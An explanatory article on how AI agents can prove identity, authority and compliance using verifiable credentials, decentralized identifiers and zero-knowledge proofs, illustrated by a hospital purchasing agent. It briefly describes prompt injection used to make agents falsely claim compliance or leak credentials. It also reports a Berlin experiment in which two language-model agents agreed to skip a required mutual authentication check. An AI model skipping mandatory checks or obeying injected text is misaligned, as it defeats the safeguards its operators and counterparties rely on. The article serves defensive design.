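# Proving an AI agent's compliance without revealing private data: verifiable credentials, decentralized identifiers and zero-knowledge proofs

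## What an agent may have to prove, and the cryptography this uses

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as calling tools or placing orders, on behalf of a person or an organisation. Strangers who deal with an agent may want evidence of who runs it, what it is allowed to do, which software it consists of, or whether it follows some rule. That evidence is often in records that the agent's operator (the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it) does not want to hand over. Researchers and standards bodies are working on this problem with three main techniques. Verifiable credentials are sets of claims that one party signs and another can check without contacting the signer. Decentralized identifiers are identifiers whose controller proves control with a private key. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

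Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent places a €12,000 order with a wholesaler's order-taking agent. The hospital has set a limit of €50,000 per order, which it keeps private because a supplier who knew the limit would know how high to quote. The wholesaler ships on credit and wants some assurance before sending the goods. Its questions fall into six kinds.

| Kind of claim | What the wholesaler wants to know | What the hospital keeps private |
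|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent | Which organisation will pay, and whom to pursue if it does not | Which employee set the agent up |
| What the agent may do | Whether the hospital authorised it to buy medical supplies, and until when | Its other permissions |
| A fact about private data | Whether €12,000 lies within the limit | The limit itself |
| Which software and model it runs | Whether this is the version that an auditor examined | Code, instructions and model weights |
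| That a computation is correct | Whether the hospital's approval model really produced the approval attached to the order | The weights and the inputs |
| How the agent behaves | Whether it has kept to the purchasing rules, and will go on doing so | Logs of its dealings with other suppliers |

A signed statement from the hospital can establish who is responsible for the agent and what it may do, as long as the wholesaler can recognize the hospital's signature. It is weak evidence of which program is currently running on a server, so engineers use enclaves, parts of a processor that isolate a program and can report which program it is. The agent's behaviour is even harder to prove, because the agent has not yet chosen most of the actions in question.

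Evidence for one kind of claim about an agent does not establish another. *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a proposal that treats an agent's program file as its identity, notes that logging in with a key guarantees neither the operator's real-world identity nor the integrity of the agent's code. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that authenticating an agent to a website does not establish that a language model is taking part, since an ordinary script can use the same identity.

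### What an API key proves

Most services that deal with software today rely on API keys. An API key is a long random string that the wholesaler would give the hospital once and that the hospital's software would send with every request. The wholesaler can then tell that the sender has the key, but not whether the sender is the purchasing agent, another program in the hospital that shares the key, or a thief. The key also doesn't record what the hospital allowed the agent to buy, and it works only with this wholesaler. Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that API tokens usually belong to a user or a device and don't identify anyone across different services, and that if a request also includes the AI system's name, an attacker can copy the name.

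A borrowed human login has the same defect, and it also makes the agent look like a person to the service. Biometric Update's *Indicio* recounts a hypothetical case from a webinar held by Indicio, a company that sells credentials for agents. A traveller gives a household assistant her frequent-flyer login so that it can watch fares, and one night the agent redeems 120,000 of her miles. The airline sees a valid login and a redemption, so it can't tell whether, for example, her husband asked the agent about a flight or someone hijacked the account. According to the same webinar, United has said that it will block unauthorised third-party agents, while Delta lets agents book through a customer's authenticated account and holds the customer responsible. Indicio has a product to sell, but both policies do look like ways of coping with the same missing information.

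*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys, while others let agents inherit credentials made for people. The figures come from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a survey by the API-management company Gravitee. The survey sampled 919 security executives and practitioners, according to *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026).

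Other surveys give mixed results. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports 228 survey responses from January 2026. It found that 43% of organisations use shared service accounts for their agents, 31% let agents operate under human identities, and 52% use workload identities, which belong to a piece of software (respondents could evidently pick more than one). In an earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), with 285 responses from autumn 2025, 44% used or planned to use static API keys, and only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all their environments. By contrast, SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders in which 54.5% said they require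 and enforce a unique identity for each agent, 32.2% said they had such a rule but enforced it inconsistently, and only 3% reported shared or inherited credentials.

The 3% and 43% figures are too far apart to describe the same practice. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions, since one survey asked about the organisation's rule and the other about the accounts its agents use. Part may come from respondents' optimism. In the survey with the 3% figure, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents access scoped to the task. Companies that sell products for this problem also sponsored all four surveys. Borrowed credentials are clearly common, but the exact share is unknown. The share matters less to the wholesaler than it may seem, because even a hospital that gives every agent its own entry in an internal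 directory has not given outsiders anything they can check.

The agent's own statement to the wholesaler that the order is within its limit is poor evidence. Gopalakrishna gives three reasons not to rely on a language model's word. An attacker can hide instructions in text that the agent reads (a prompt injection) and make it falsely claim compliance. Language models are also unreliable at exact numerical checks, and their answers vary from one run to the next. Finally, a statement such as "I verified; the value is within policy" doesn't identify the exact rule or its version, so the operator can disown it later. The other usual approach, sending the wholesaler the records to check, reveals the limit.

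### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same hash, the slightest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same hash. Two parties can therefore confirm that they hold the same contract, or the same large file of model weights, by comparing hashes.

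A digital signature uses two keys, a private one that the hospital keeps and a public one that it publishes. The hospital's software computes the signature from the private key and the message, and anyone with the public key can check it. If someone changes €12,000 to €21,000 on the way, the check fails. The private key stays with the hospital, whereas an API key is sent to the wholesaler with every request, so a break-in at the wholesaler can expose it. But a signature proves only that someone with the private key signed this exact message, so a false statement signed by the hospital also passes the check.

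A commitment fixes a secret value without revealing it. It has to be hiding, so that nobody can work out the value from the commitment, and binding, so that whoever made it cannot later claim a different value. A plain hash of "50,000" would be binding but would hide very little, because the wholesaler could hash every round number up to a million and look for a match. The hospital therefore mixes a long random number into the commitment and keeps both that number and the limit secret.

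Verifiable credentials use signatures and involve three parties. The issuer signs the claims; here the hospital might sign "this agent may order medical supplies for us until 31 December". The holder, usually the agent's wallet software, stores the credential and presents it. The verifier, here the wholesaler, can check the signature on its own using the issuer's public key. The check is useful only if the wholesaler already knows which public key is the hospital's, and decentralized identifiers are one way to publish that key.

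A credential is a file, so anyone who intercepts it can present it. To prevent this, the issuer writes the agent's public key into the credential, and the agent has to prove that it holds the matching private key, preferably without sending that key anywhere.

### A zero-knowledge proof in small numbers

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff described how to do this sort of thing in 1985. A zero-knowledge proof involves a prover, who knows a secret, and a verifier, who does not, and it has three properties:

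- Completeness: if the statement is true and the prover follows the procedure, the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept, however it cheats, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier could have produced everything it sees in the exchange by itself, without the secret. The exchange therefore gives it nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

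The standard example is Claus Schnorr's identification protocol, which Gopalakrishna works through with numbers small enough to check by hand. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The successive powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1, and then they repeat. This cycle has 11 values, so g = 2 has order 11 and its exponents can be reduced modulo 11.

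The agent's private key is x = 7, and its public key is y = 2⁷ mod 23 = 128 mod 23 = 13. The wholesaler knows the public key because the hospital's credential contains it, and wants to check that the agent knows the private key.

1. The agent picks a random number, w = 3, uses it once only (hence "nonce") and sends a = 2³ = 8.
2. The wholesaler sends back a random challenge, e = 5.
3. The agent computes z = w + e·x = 3 + 5·7 = 38, which leaves 5 modulo 11, and sends z = 5.
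4. The wholesaler checks whether gᶻ = a·yᵉ. On the left, 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. On the right, 13⁵ leaves 4, and 8·4 = 32 also leaves 9. The two sides agree, and the wholesaler accepts.

An honest agent always passes, since gᶻ = gʷ⁺ᵉˣ = gʷ·(gˣ)ᵉ = a·yᵉ. Anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same a could work out the private key x. For a = 8, the right answer to e = 5 is 5, and the right answer to e = 6 is 3 + 42 = 45, which is 1 modulo 11. The challenges differ by 1 and the answers by −4, which is 7 modulo 11, and 7 is the private key. Somebody without x can therefore prepare for one challenge at most, and with eleven possible challenges has a one in eleven chance of passing. Real systems use groups whose order has some 77 digits, which makes that chance negligible. The agent must never use a nonce twice, because a wholesaler that saw both answers could compute the private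 key in the same way.

The conversation told the wholesaler nothing about x, because the wholesaler could have made up the whole record by working backwards. For example, it could pick z = 4 and e = 2, then calculate a = gᶻ·y⁻ᵉ, which comes to 2. The check passes, with 16 on both sides, even though the calculation never used the key, 7. A wholesaler that picks its challenges at random can fabricate records indistinguishable from real ones this way, so a real record cannot contain information about the key. With numbers this small, the wholesaler could read x off the list of powers above, but for large groups nobody knows a feasible way to find x on an ordinary computer. This is called the discrete logarithm problem. The real conversation still convinces the wholesaler because it chose the challenge after receiving a, and then got a correct answer.

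The wholesaler did learn that the other party holds the private key for 13. Like an API key, this proves possession of a secret, but the wholesaler never sees the secret and cannot reuse what it saw. The agent's authority comes from the hospital's signature on a credential that ties the key to a permission. A thief who copies the agent's private key will always pass Schnorr's test.

### Replacing the challenge with a hash

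A live challenge requires the wholesaler to be online, and the record of it cannot convince the wholesaler's auditor afterwards, because anyone can fabricate such a record. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir devised the usual solution in 1986. The agent computes the challenge e itself, as a hash of the statement, the value a and whatever else the proof should cover. It cannot choose e first and work backwards to a, because it needs a to compute e, and a small change to a changes e unpredictably. The security argument treats the hash as a truly random function, an idealisation that cryptographers mostly accept.

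The proof is now a single message that anyone can check at any time. This is useful to an auditor, but it is a drawback for a hospital that wanted to convince only one wholesaler.

If the designers leave part of the statement or its context out of the hash, an attacker may be able to turn a valid proof into a different one that also passes. Gopalakrishna's system includes in the hash the rule's identifier and version, a one-time number for the request, the order reference and the identities of both agents. When he replayed a valid proof under a different one-time number or a different version of the rule, the check failed. Someone at the hospital therefore couldn't reuse the proof for Monday's order to place another on Tuesday.

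Schnorr's protocol proves only that the prover knows an exponent. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that a zero-knowledge proof exists for every statement in the class NP, roughly those that a computer can check quickly once it has the secret. "The limit in this commitment is at least €12,000" and "this model produced this output" are both such statements, though proving them takes very different amounts of computation.

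A Pedersen commitment, which rests on the same mathematics, lets the wholesaler do arithmetic on a number it cannot see. To commit to a value v, the hospital picks a random r and publishes C = gᵛ·hʳ, where h is a second base and nobody knows which power of g it is. The commitment hides v perfectly, because for any other value some r would have given the same C. It also binds the hospital to v, as long as discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, and dividing by a power of g subtracts a known amount. If C contains the limit of 50,000, the wholesaler can divide C by g¹²⁰⁰⁰ to get a commitment to 38,000, the room left under the limit, without seeing either number. The hospital's agent then only has to prove that the number in the new commitment is not negative.

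### Where agent identifiers come from

Keys and proofs must refer to something, and for AI systems the choice was not obvious. Company and model names are too broad, since a company name covers thousands of agents and a model name covers millions of conversations. Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 to identify the instance, roughly one user's continuous session with a system, because instances of the same model can behave differently after different instructions or a hijacking. They compared an instance's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history. Their ID contains an identifier and a set of attributes, such as a system card (the developer's documentation), past incidents, or links to the agents that created this one.

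The paper also sets out four conditions for relying on such an ID. The ID must arrive unaltered, come from its supposed author and belong to the instance that presents it, and the recipient must trust the author. Encrypted connections and signatures address the first two conditions. Preventing an attacker from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent also requires a link between the ID and what the instance sends. The paper sets aside trust in the author and the accuracy of the ID's information. It notes that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the GPT-4 system card, so an ID that linked to that card could have passed every cryptographic check and still misinformed the reader.

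Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and wanted agents without IDs to keep their access to services. The later *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) separates identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to an existing legal identity, from certification, which would provide assurance about the agent's behaviour and properties, and still uses the ID to hold both. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. The hospital's agent needs a global identifier because the wholesaler is in a separate domain.

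Practice has moved more slowly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that only 7 publish the stable identifying strings and network addresses that would let a website recognise them. One of the 30, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests, so a website can use a published key to check that a request came from it. The index found no documentation that 21 of the agents tell users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI.

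## Giving an agent an identifier and credentials

To check anything about the purchasing agent, the wholesaler needs an identifier it can look up and a signed statement from the hospital about the agent that uses that identifier. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, publishes specifications for both. The hospital creates keys for the agent, publishes a decentralized identifier (DID) document that contains the public key, and issues a credential. When the agent places its order, it presents the credential in response to a fresh challenge from the wholesaler, which then runs a series of checks.

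### Keys and the DID document

The hospital first generates a key pair for the agent, or preferably two. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which the agent signs its everyday messages with an operational key, while only a separate administrative key can change the agent's published record. A thief who breaks into the agent's software then gets the operational key, which the hospital can replace using the administrative key. The prototype stores its keys locally, which is convenient for an experiment, but if an agent can read its own key store, an attacker could trick it into sending out a key. A hospital would do better to keep the keys in a separate program that signs on request and never releases them.

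Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1*, define a DID as a text in three parts: the letters "did", the name of a method, and a string whose form depends on the method. A method is a set of rules for creating an identifier, looking it up, updating its record and deactivating it. Some methods rule out updates or deactivation. The purchasing agent could use a method with the name "web", which tells the wholesaler's software to fetch a file from the hospital's website. That file is the DID document. Shortened, it might look like this:

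```
{
  "id": "did:web:hospital.example:agents:purchasing",
  "controller": "did:web:hospital.example",
  "verificationMethod": [{
    "id": "#key-1",
    "type": "Multikey",
    "controller": "did:web:hospital.example:agents:purchasing",
    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6Mkf5rG..."
  }],
  "authentication": ["#key-1"]
}
```

The `id` field repeats the DID so the wholesaler's software can confirm it has the right document. The first `controller` field names the party that may change the document, here the hospital. The `verificationMethod` field lists public keys, each with a name, a format and the key itself. The `authentication` field lists the keys that the agent may use to prove it controls the identifier. A document can also have an `assertionMethod` field, which lists keys for signing claims about others. The hospital has left it out, so a wholesaler that follows the rules will reject any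 credential signed with the agent's key. An attacker who takes over the purchasing agent therefore can't use it to authorise more agents.

The document contains no claims about what the agent is or may do. Anyone can create a DID, including a fraudster, so the wholesaler also needs to see a credential.

### The credential

The hospital has a DID of its own, and uses the key behind it to sign a credential about the agent:

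```
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "PurchasingAgentCredential"],
  "issuer": "did:web:hospital.example",
  "validFrom": "2026-10-01T00:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2026-12-31T23:59:59Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:web:hospital.example:agents:purchasing",
    "mayOrder": "medical supplies"
  },
  "credentialStatus": {
    "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
    "statusPurpose": "revocation",
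    "statusListIndex": "94567",
    "statusListCredential": "hospital.example/status/1"
  },
  "proof": {
    "type": "DataIntegrityProof",
    "cryptosuite": "eddsa-jcs-2022",
    "verificationMethod": "did:web:hospital.example#key-1",
    "proofPurpose": "assertionMethod",
    "proofValue": "z5Tq9..."
  }
}
```

The first lines give the credential's type, issuer and validity dates. The claims are in `credentialSubject`, whose `id` field ties them to the agent's DID. W3C defines most of the field names, but `mayOrder` is the hospital's own, so the wholesaler has to know what it means. A real permission needs more detail, which the next section covers. The `credentialStatus` field shows where the wholesaler can check whether the hospital has revoked the credential. The `proof` field contains the signature, the signing method and the name of the key for checking it. The credential does not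 include the €50,000 limit.

Two JSON files (JSON is the text format used here) can have the same content but differ in spacing or field order, which gives them different hashes. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to handle this. The issuer's software puts the credential into a standard form and then hashes it. It does the same with the details in the `proof` field, apart from the signature value, then joins the two hashes and signs the result. An attacker therefore can't alter the claims or the signature's stated purpose without invalidating the signature.

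Unlike the hospital, which knows first-hand what its agent may buy, an outside issuer has to investigate before it signs. In Xu and colleagues' design, the issuer asks for a signed statement from whoever controls the agent, checks the agent's text for a statistical watermark that identifies the language model, and sends a test query to each tool the agent supposedly has. It can also run a benchmark and write the score into the credential. Their sample credential records a score of 0.785 on AgentBench, a set of tests for agents. The paper measures the size of the credentials (1.23 kilobytes on average) but not how often these investigations would catch a false claim.

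### The presentation and the checks

The wholesaler sends the agent's wallet software a long random number called the challenge. The wallet puts the credential, the challenge and the wholesaler's domain name into one message, which W3C calls a verifiable presentation, and signs it with the agent's private key. The challenge prevents a thief from replaying a recorded presentation.

The domain name prevents a less obvious attack, in which a dishonest supplier impersonates the purchasing agent. When the agent sends it an order, the supplier could contact the wholesaler, claiming to be the agent. It could then pass the wholesaler's challenge to the real agent as its own and forward the answer. But the wholesaler will notice that the presentation was meant for someone else, because the agent's wallet signed the supplier's domain name.

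When the presentation arrives, the wholesaler's software should make these checks:

1. Look up the agent's DID and take the current public key from the document.
2. Check the signature on the presentation with that key. This shows that the sender holds the agent's private key.
3. Compare the challenge and the domain name with the ones it sent.
4. Look up the issuer's DID and check the signature on the credential.
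5. Confirm that the credential's subject is the agent that presented it. Without this step, an agent could present a credential stolen from another agent and sign with its own key.
6. Check the dates.
7. Check the status list for a revocation.
8. Decide whether the issuer is entitled to make the claim. The hospital can authorise its own purchases, but its word that it pays its bills on time is worth less.

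The first seven checks are mechanical. For the eighth, Xu and colleagues assume the verifier already has a list of trusted issuers. Their published procedure also leaves out the seventh check, so a wholesaler that followed the procedure would accept a revoked credential until the credential expired.

The purchasing agent should run the same checks on the wholesaler's agent, since it is about to commit the hospital to pay €12,000.

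### Who can alter the record

The DID method determines who can change the agent's public key, and therefore who could impersonate the agent. Most proposals use one of three kinds of method. A key-only method, such as did:key, derives both the identifier and the document from the public key by a fixed rule, so there is nothing to publish. A web-hosted method stores the document in a file on a website. A ledger method records the keys in a shared database, often a blockchain, with copies on many computers.

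| Method | Who can alter the record | What the hospital can do if someone steals the agent's key |
|---|---|---|
| Key only | Nobody, because the identifier is the key in another form | Abandon the identifier, create a new one and reissue every credential |
| Web-hosted | Whoever controls the web server or the domain name | Replace the key in the file and keep the identifier |
| Ledger | Whoever holds the key that authorises changes | Enter a new key and keep the identifier, unless the thief also has the key that authorises changes |

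No method can detect the theft, because a thief with a copy of the key passes the same test as the owner. Sporny and colleagues therefore advise against relying only on proof that someone holds the key when the stakes are high. For example, the wholesaler might confirm an unusually large order with a person at the hospital.

Replacing a key makes old orders harder to check. If the hospital removes a stolen key from the document on Tuesday, the wholesaler's auditor cannot use the current document to check an honest order from Monday and needs the version that was in force that day. Ledgers keep past versions, but past versions of a file on a website are lost unless the hospital or the wholesaler saves copies. Copies can also be dangerously out of date. Xu and colleagues' software keeps documents in memory to avoid repeated lookups, and a copy made on Monday would still contain the stolen key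 on Tuesday.

Ledger methods also take time and money. Xu and colleagues registered an agent 100 times on a test network for Ethereum, a public blockchain. Registration took 15.37 seconds on average and would have cost about $0.88 at the main network's average prices over the preceding year. A web-hosted identifier looks like the better choice for the hospital, because the wholesaler already knows the hospital's domain name and would probably learn of a hijacking quickly.

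### Revoking a credential

If the hospital retires the agent in November, its credential is still valid until 31 December. The hospital could publish a web page showing each credential's current status, but each visit to that page would show it when and with whom the agent was doing business. This matters a lot if the issuer is an outside auditor, though it may not matter to a hospital that watches its own agent.

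The bitstring status list is a long row of bits, one per credential, with 0 for valid and 1 for revoked. To check the credential above, which has number 94,567, the wholesaler downloads the whole list, checks the issuer's signature on it and looks at that bit. W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2024) sets a minimum length of 131,072 entries, which take up 16 kilobytes. When the issuer has revoked only a few credentials, the list compresses to a few hundred bytes, because it is almost all zeros. The issuer can see that somebody downloaded the list, but not which of up to 131,072 credentials they checked.

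This protection depends on how many credentials are actually in the list, which can be far fewer than its length suggests. In a mailing-list message from June 2025, Sporny described how a malicious issuer could track a credential exactly by making it the only active one in a full-length list. He also agreed that a list gives less privacy when its credentials expire at very different times, because the number still active shrinks. A hospital with a dozen agents would have the same problem even if it acted honestly. It could share a list with other hospitals through a common provider, or the wholesaler could download the list at fixed times, whether or not it has an order to check.

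Revocation also takes time to have an effect. In an example with a trading agent on a blockchain, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes delaying trades above $10,000 by 64 blocks, about 13 minutes. A block is a batch of entries, and the network needs about 20 more blocks before an entry becomes final. If the owner revokes the agent's permission 5 blocks after a suspicious trade, the revocation is final at block 25 and stops the trade, but if the owner waits 50 blocks, it is final only at block 70, after the trade has taken effect. The wholesaler can get the same protection more easily by checking the status list again just before the goods leave the warehouse.

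Alternatively, the hospital can issue credentials that last only a few hours, so that it seldom needs to revoke one. Its issuing system then has to stay online, and a failure would stop the hospital's purchasing.

### What the identifier should name

"The purchasing agent" could mean several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model (the trained weights), the configured agent (a model with particular instructions, tools and credentials), the workload (one running process), and the delegated identity (authority that comes from a person or organisation). One configuration can run as thousands of processes at once, and each may last only a minute.

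Model and company names are too broad to identify a single agent, as Chan and colleagues argued. If one agent started placing absurd orders, a wholesaler that knew only the operator's name would have to block the whole hospital. A hash of the weights is also too broad because all agents built from the same release share it, as Ramil and colleagues point out. In their framework, only the DID has to be unique.

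The most useful arrangement for this order is to give the DID to the configured agent, name the hospital as the issuer of its credential, and give each running process its own key. The DID document can list several keys, so the wholesaler can record which process signed an order, and the hospital can remove one key without stopping the other processes. If all the copies shared one key, a thief who stole it from one machine would compromise them all, and nobody could tell which copy had placed an order. A separate ledger entry for every process would make little sense at 15 seconds each. For very short-lived processes, a temporary certificate signed by the configured agent's key is probably more practical than constantly changing the document.

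A DID for the configured agent stays the same when the hospital changes the configuration. Sporny and colleagues give the similar example of a sole trader who incorporates as a limited company and keeps using the same DID, although the tax authority now regards the business as a different entity. The hospital could likewise replace the agent's model, and every signature would still pass verification.

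Ramil and colleagues try to close this gap by registering a hash of the model and watching the agent's behaviour for signs of a swap. In their worked example, an agent's response time averages 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15, and the system raises an alarm if it moves more than 45 milliseconds from that average. A response time of 280 milliseconds triggers the alarm, but a swap that raised it to 230 would go unnoticed, and a slow network could cause a false alarm. The paper acknowledges both limits. Response time also seems a poor clue to which model is running. The proofs show that the system detects swaps that change a measured quantity by more than the threshold, but not how many real swaps would do so, and the paper reports no experiments.

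The same paper relies on the cost of registration to deter people from creating masses of fake agents. At the price Xu and colleagues measured, registering a thousand would cost about $880, which would not deter a serious fraudster. But a fraudster can't easily get a thousand credentials from issuers that the wholesaler trusts.

### An experiment with language models in charge

Ordinary software could carry out every step described so far. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025), Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues from the Technical University of Berlin tested what happens when language models carry out the steps instead. They built two security domains to represent two organisations, with two agents in each. The agents had tools for signing and checking, since a language model can't reliably do that arithmetic itself, but only a written prompt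 specified the order of the steps. The researchers chose this design because a language model can interpret claims in free text and a prompt is easy to adapt.

The researchers tested three processes. In the first, an agent held a basic credential stating only that it was an agent. It had to authenticate itself to an issuing agent in its own domain, check that agent in return and obtain a fuller credential. The second process was the same but took place in the other domain, which used different agent software (AutoGen instead of LangChain). In the third, agents from the two domains used their fuller credentials to authenticate each other over A2A, an open protocol for communication between agents. The researchers ran each of the first two processes 100 times and the third 10 times with each of four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), for a total of 840 runs.

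Completion rates varied widely. GPT-4.1 finished nearly all of its runs in the AutoGen and cross-domain processes but had a low completion rate in the LangChain process, partly because the two frameworks supplied the tools differently. The prompts were largely identical. Agents also requested data that they had already received. Some authenticated successfully and then waited indefinitely instead of going on to the next step. In several cases the model damaged a credential while passing it along, by leaving out a required field or misspelling an attribute. Some checks failed through no fault of the model, because the software couldn't retrieve a file that the credential referred to.

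The damaged credentials did little harm, because they no longer matched their signatures and failed the check. A more serious error occurred in one run, when one agent failed to authenticate itself and both agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough to issue a credential, even though their prompts required it in both directions. Signatures can't prevent this error, because the agents decided not to check one.

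One such run in 840 is about 0.1%, but nobody was trying to make it happen. An attacker could try arguments on the issuing agent until one worked, so the rate with an opponent might be much higher. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on their implementation and don't show that language models could never run such procedures. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably lose fewer fields. Even so, there is no good reason to let a language model decide whether to carry out a mandatory check. A few lines of ordinary code can block a credential unless both checks have succeeded, whatever the other side argues.

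Ordinary code would also be faster. Looking up the ledger and running the tools together took less than 1% of the total time. Nearly all the rest was spent on calls to the language models, which had to read and copy out each credential several times. The researchers plan to move credential handling into deterministic code. The model would still start conversations, decide whether to share a credential and interpret free-text claims. The decision to share probably needs fixed limits too, since an attacker could use prompt injection to obtain credentials that the hospital would rather keep private.

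### Checking the agent's current state

AgentDID authenticates agents with ordinary code and uses language models for a different purpose. A credential issued in October doesn't show whether the agent is working properly in December, so Xu and colleagues add two tests at the time of contact.

In the first test, the verifier sends a new piece of text and asks the agent to summarise it, fetch the current date and compute the text's SHA-256 hash, all before a deadline. The verifier can check the hash exactly, and uses a second language model to judge whether the reply fits the tools' results. A correct and prompt answer shows that the agent is online, can follow instructions and can reach its tools. In the second test, both sides hash their record of the conversation so far, and the agent signs its hash. If the two hashes differ, one side has lost or changed part of its record. For example,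 the purchasing agent might have restarted and lost the delivery date it agreed with the wholesaler.

These tests are good at finding faults but weaker at detecting deception. An ordinary script could keep the conversation record and return the right hash even if the language model never saw the record. The agent could also pass the small task to another system. The paper includes a proof that an attacker can't fake readiness, but it defines readiness as the behaviour the test observes, so an agent that passes is ready by definition. The tests can't establish what the agent intends to do or which model produced the answer.

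A complete run took about 13.5 seconds. The identity check took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. The small task took about as long because it depended on an outside language-model service, and comparing the conversation records took less than a second. The system completed 0.07 runs per second with one pair of agents and 3.25 with 50 pairs at once, while the time per run hardly changed. But 50 pairs is a small test for a system meant to manage the identities of millions of agents. A delay of 13.5 seconds is acceptable for a €12,000 order but hard to justify for a routine question about prices.

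### Whether agents need DIDs at all

Engineers had ways to identify software long before DIDs. An X.509 certificate, the kind that secures ordinary web connections, ties a public key to a name with a signature from an authority that browsers trust. OAuth lets a service issue a token that gives an application limited access to an account. SPIFFE, a standard for programs in data centres, gives each running process a short-lived certificate after checking properties of that process. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and regulatory documents for use with agents, and rated only SPIFFE, together with the related WIMSE work, as ready for production. They found that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but not longer chains. They also note that a SPIFFE certificate shows which process is running but doesn't guarantee what that process will do next, which is also true of a DID.

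A web-hosted DID depends on much of the same infrastructure. The wholesaler fetches the DID document from a domain name the hospital rents, over a connection secured by an X.509 certificate. Anyone who hijacks the domain also gains control of the DID. A critic could reasonably ask why the hospital doesn't just put its public keys on its website.

In 2021, Google, Apple and Mozilla formally objected to W3C's plan to adopt DID 1.0. Their main complaint was that the specification standardised the form of the identifiers but no method for looking them up, so two products could both comply and still be unable to read each other's DIDs. Mozilla also objected to the energy use of some blockchains. W3C overruled the objections and adopted the standard in 2022. Version 1.1 still leaves each method to a separate specification, and compliant software doesn't have to support them all, so two compliant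 products may still be unable to read each other's DIDs. The wholesaler has to decide which methods to accept, and may turn away an honest customer who uses another one.

The argument for DIDs is strongest when the two organisations have no provider in common. Under OAuth, the wholesaler would normally have to register the hospital first, or rely on a login service that both of them trust. A hospital with 300 suppliers would have to repeat this 300 times. With a DID and a credential, the hospital publishes its keys once, and any supplier can check them. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues add that the holder of a DID can replace its keys without going back to a certificate authority. A bare public key is just as unique as a DID and needs no registrar either, so Ramil and colleagues go too far in arguing that only DIDs suit agents that are copied and retired at machine speed across platforms that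 don't trust each other. DIDs add a common format for looking up the current key behind a lasting identifier.

An identifier and credentials don't settle whom to trust. In the Berlin experiment, each domain had to accept the other's issuer in advance, and Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues say that how to identify trustworthy issuers remains unresolved. Both domains also had to trust the Canadian province of British Columbia, which operates the test ledger they used, because neither had a part in running it.

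The hospital can also use verifiable credentials without DIDs. In the standard example that Bernstein and colleagues use, an ordinary web address identifies the person whom the credential describes, and the proof can contain the public key. The systems can also be combined, and Ramil and colleagues regard SPIFFE as a complement to their framework. The hospital could sensibly use SPIFFE certificates for the processes on its own servers and signed credentials for outsiders. It would publish the keys on its website in whatever format its suppliers can read. A ledger is worth using when an identifier has to outlast the operator's domain name, or when no participant will rely on another's web server.

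## Proving what an agent is permitted to do

The hospital's credential for its purchasing agent contains one permission, to order "medical supplies". The wholesaler can't tell whether the agent may spend €12,000 or €900,000, or whether it may hand the job to another agent. A delegation credential settles such questions in advance by setting out what the agent may do, on whose behalf and until when, in fields that ordinary software can compare with an order.

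### The fields of a delegation credential

Leaving out the parts that the previous section explained, the hospital might write:

```
{
  "issuer": "did:web:hospital.example",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:web:hospital.example:agents:purchasing",
    "onBehalfOf": "did:web:hospital.example",
    "action": "placeOrder",
    "goods": ["medical supplies"],
    "deliverTo": "main hospital",
    "maxPerOrder": "50000 EUR",
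    "furtherSteps": 2
  },
  "validUntil": "2026-12-31T23:59:59Z"
}
```

The `issuer` signs the credential, and `onBehalfOf` names the principal, the party that has to pay. Here the hospital is both. If the agent passes part of its permission to another agent, it becomes the issuer of the new credential, but the hospital is still the principal. The `id` field again names the agent that receives the permission.

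The next three fields define what the agent may do. Product codes from a shared catalogue would work better than the words "medical supplies", because two companies may disagree about what those words cover. The delivery address makes theft less attractive, because a thief who orders gloves in the hospital's name can only have them sent to the hospital.

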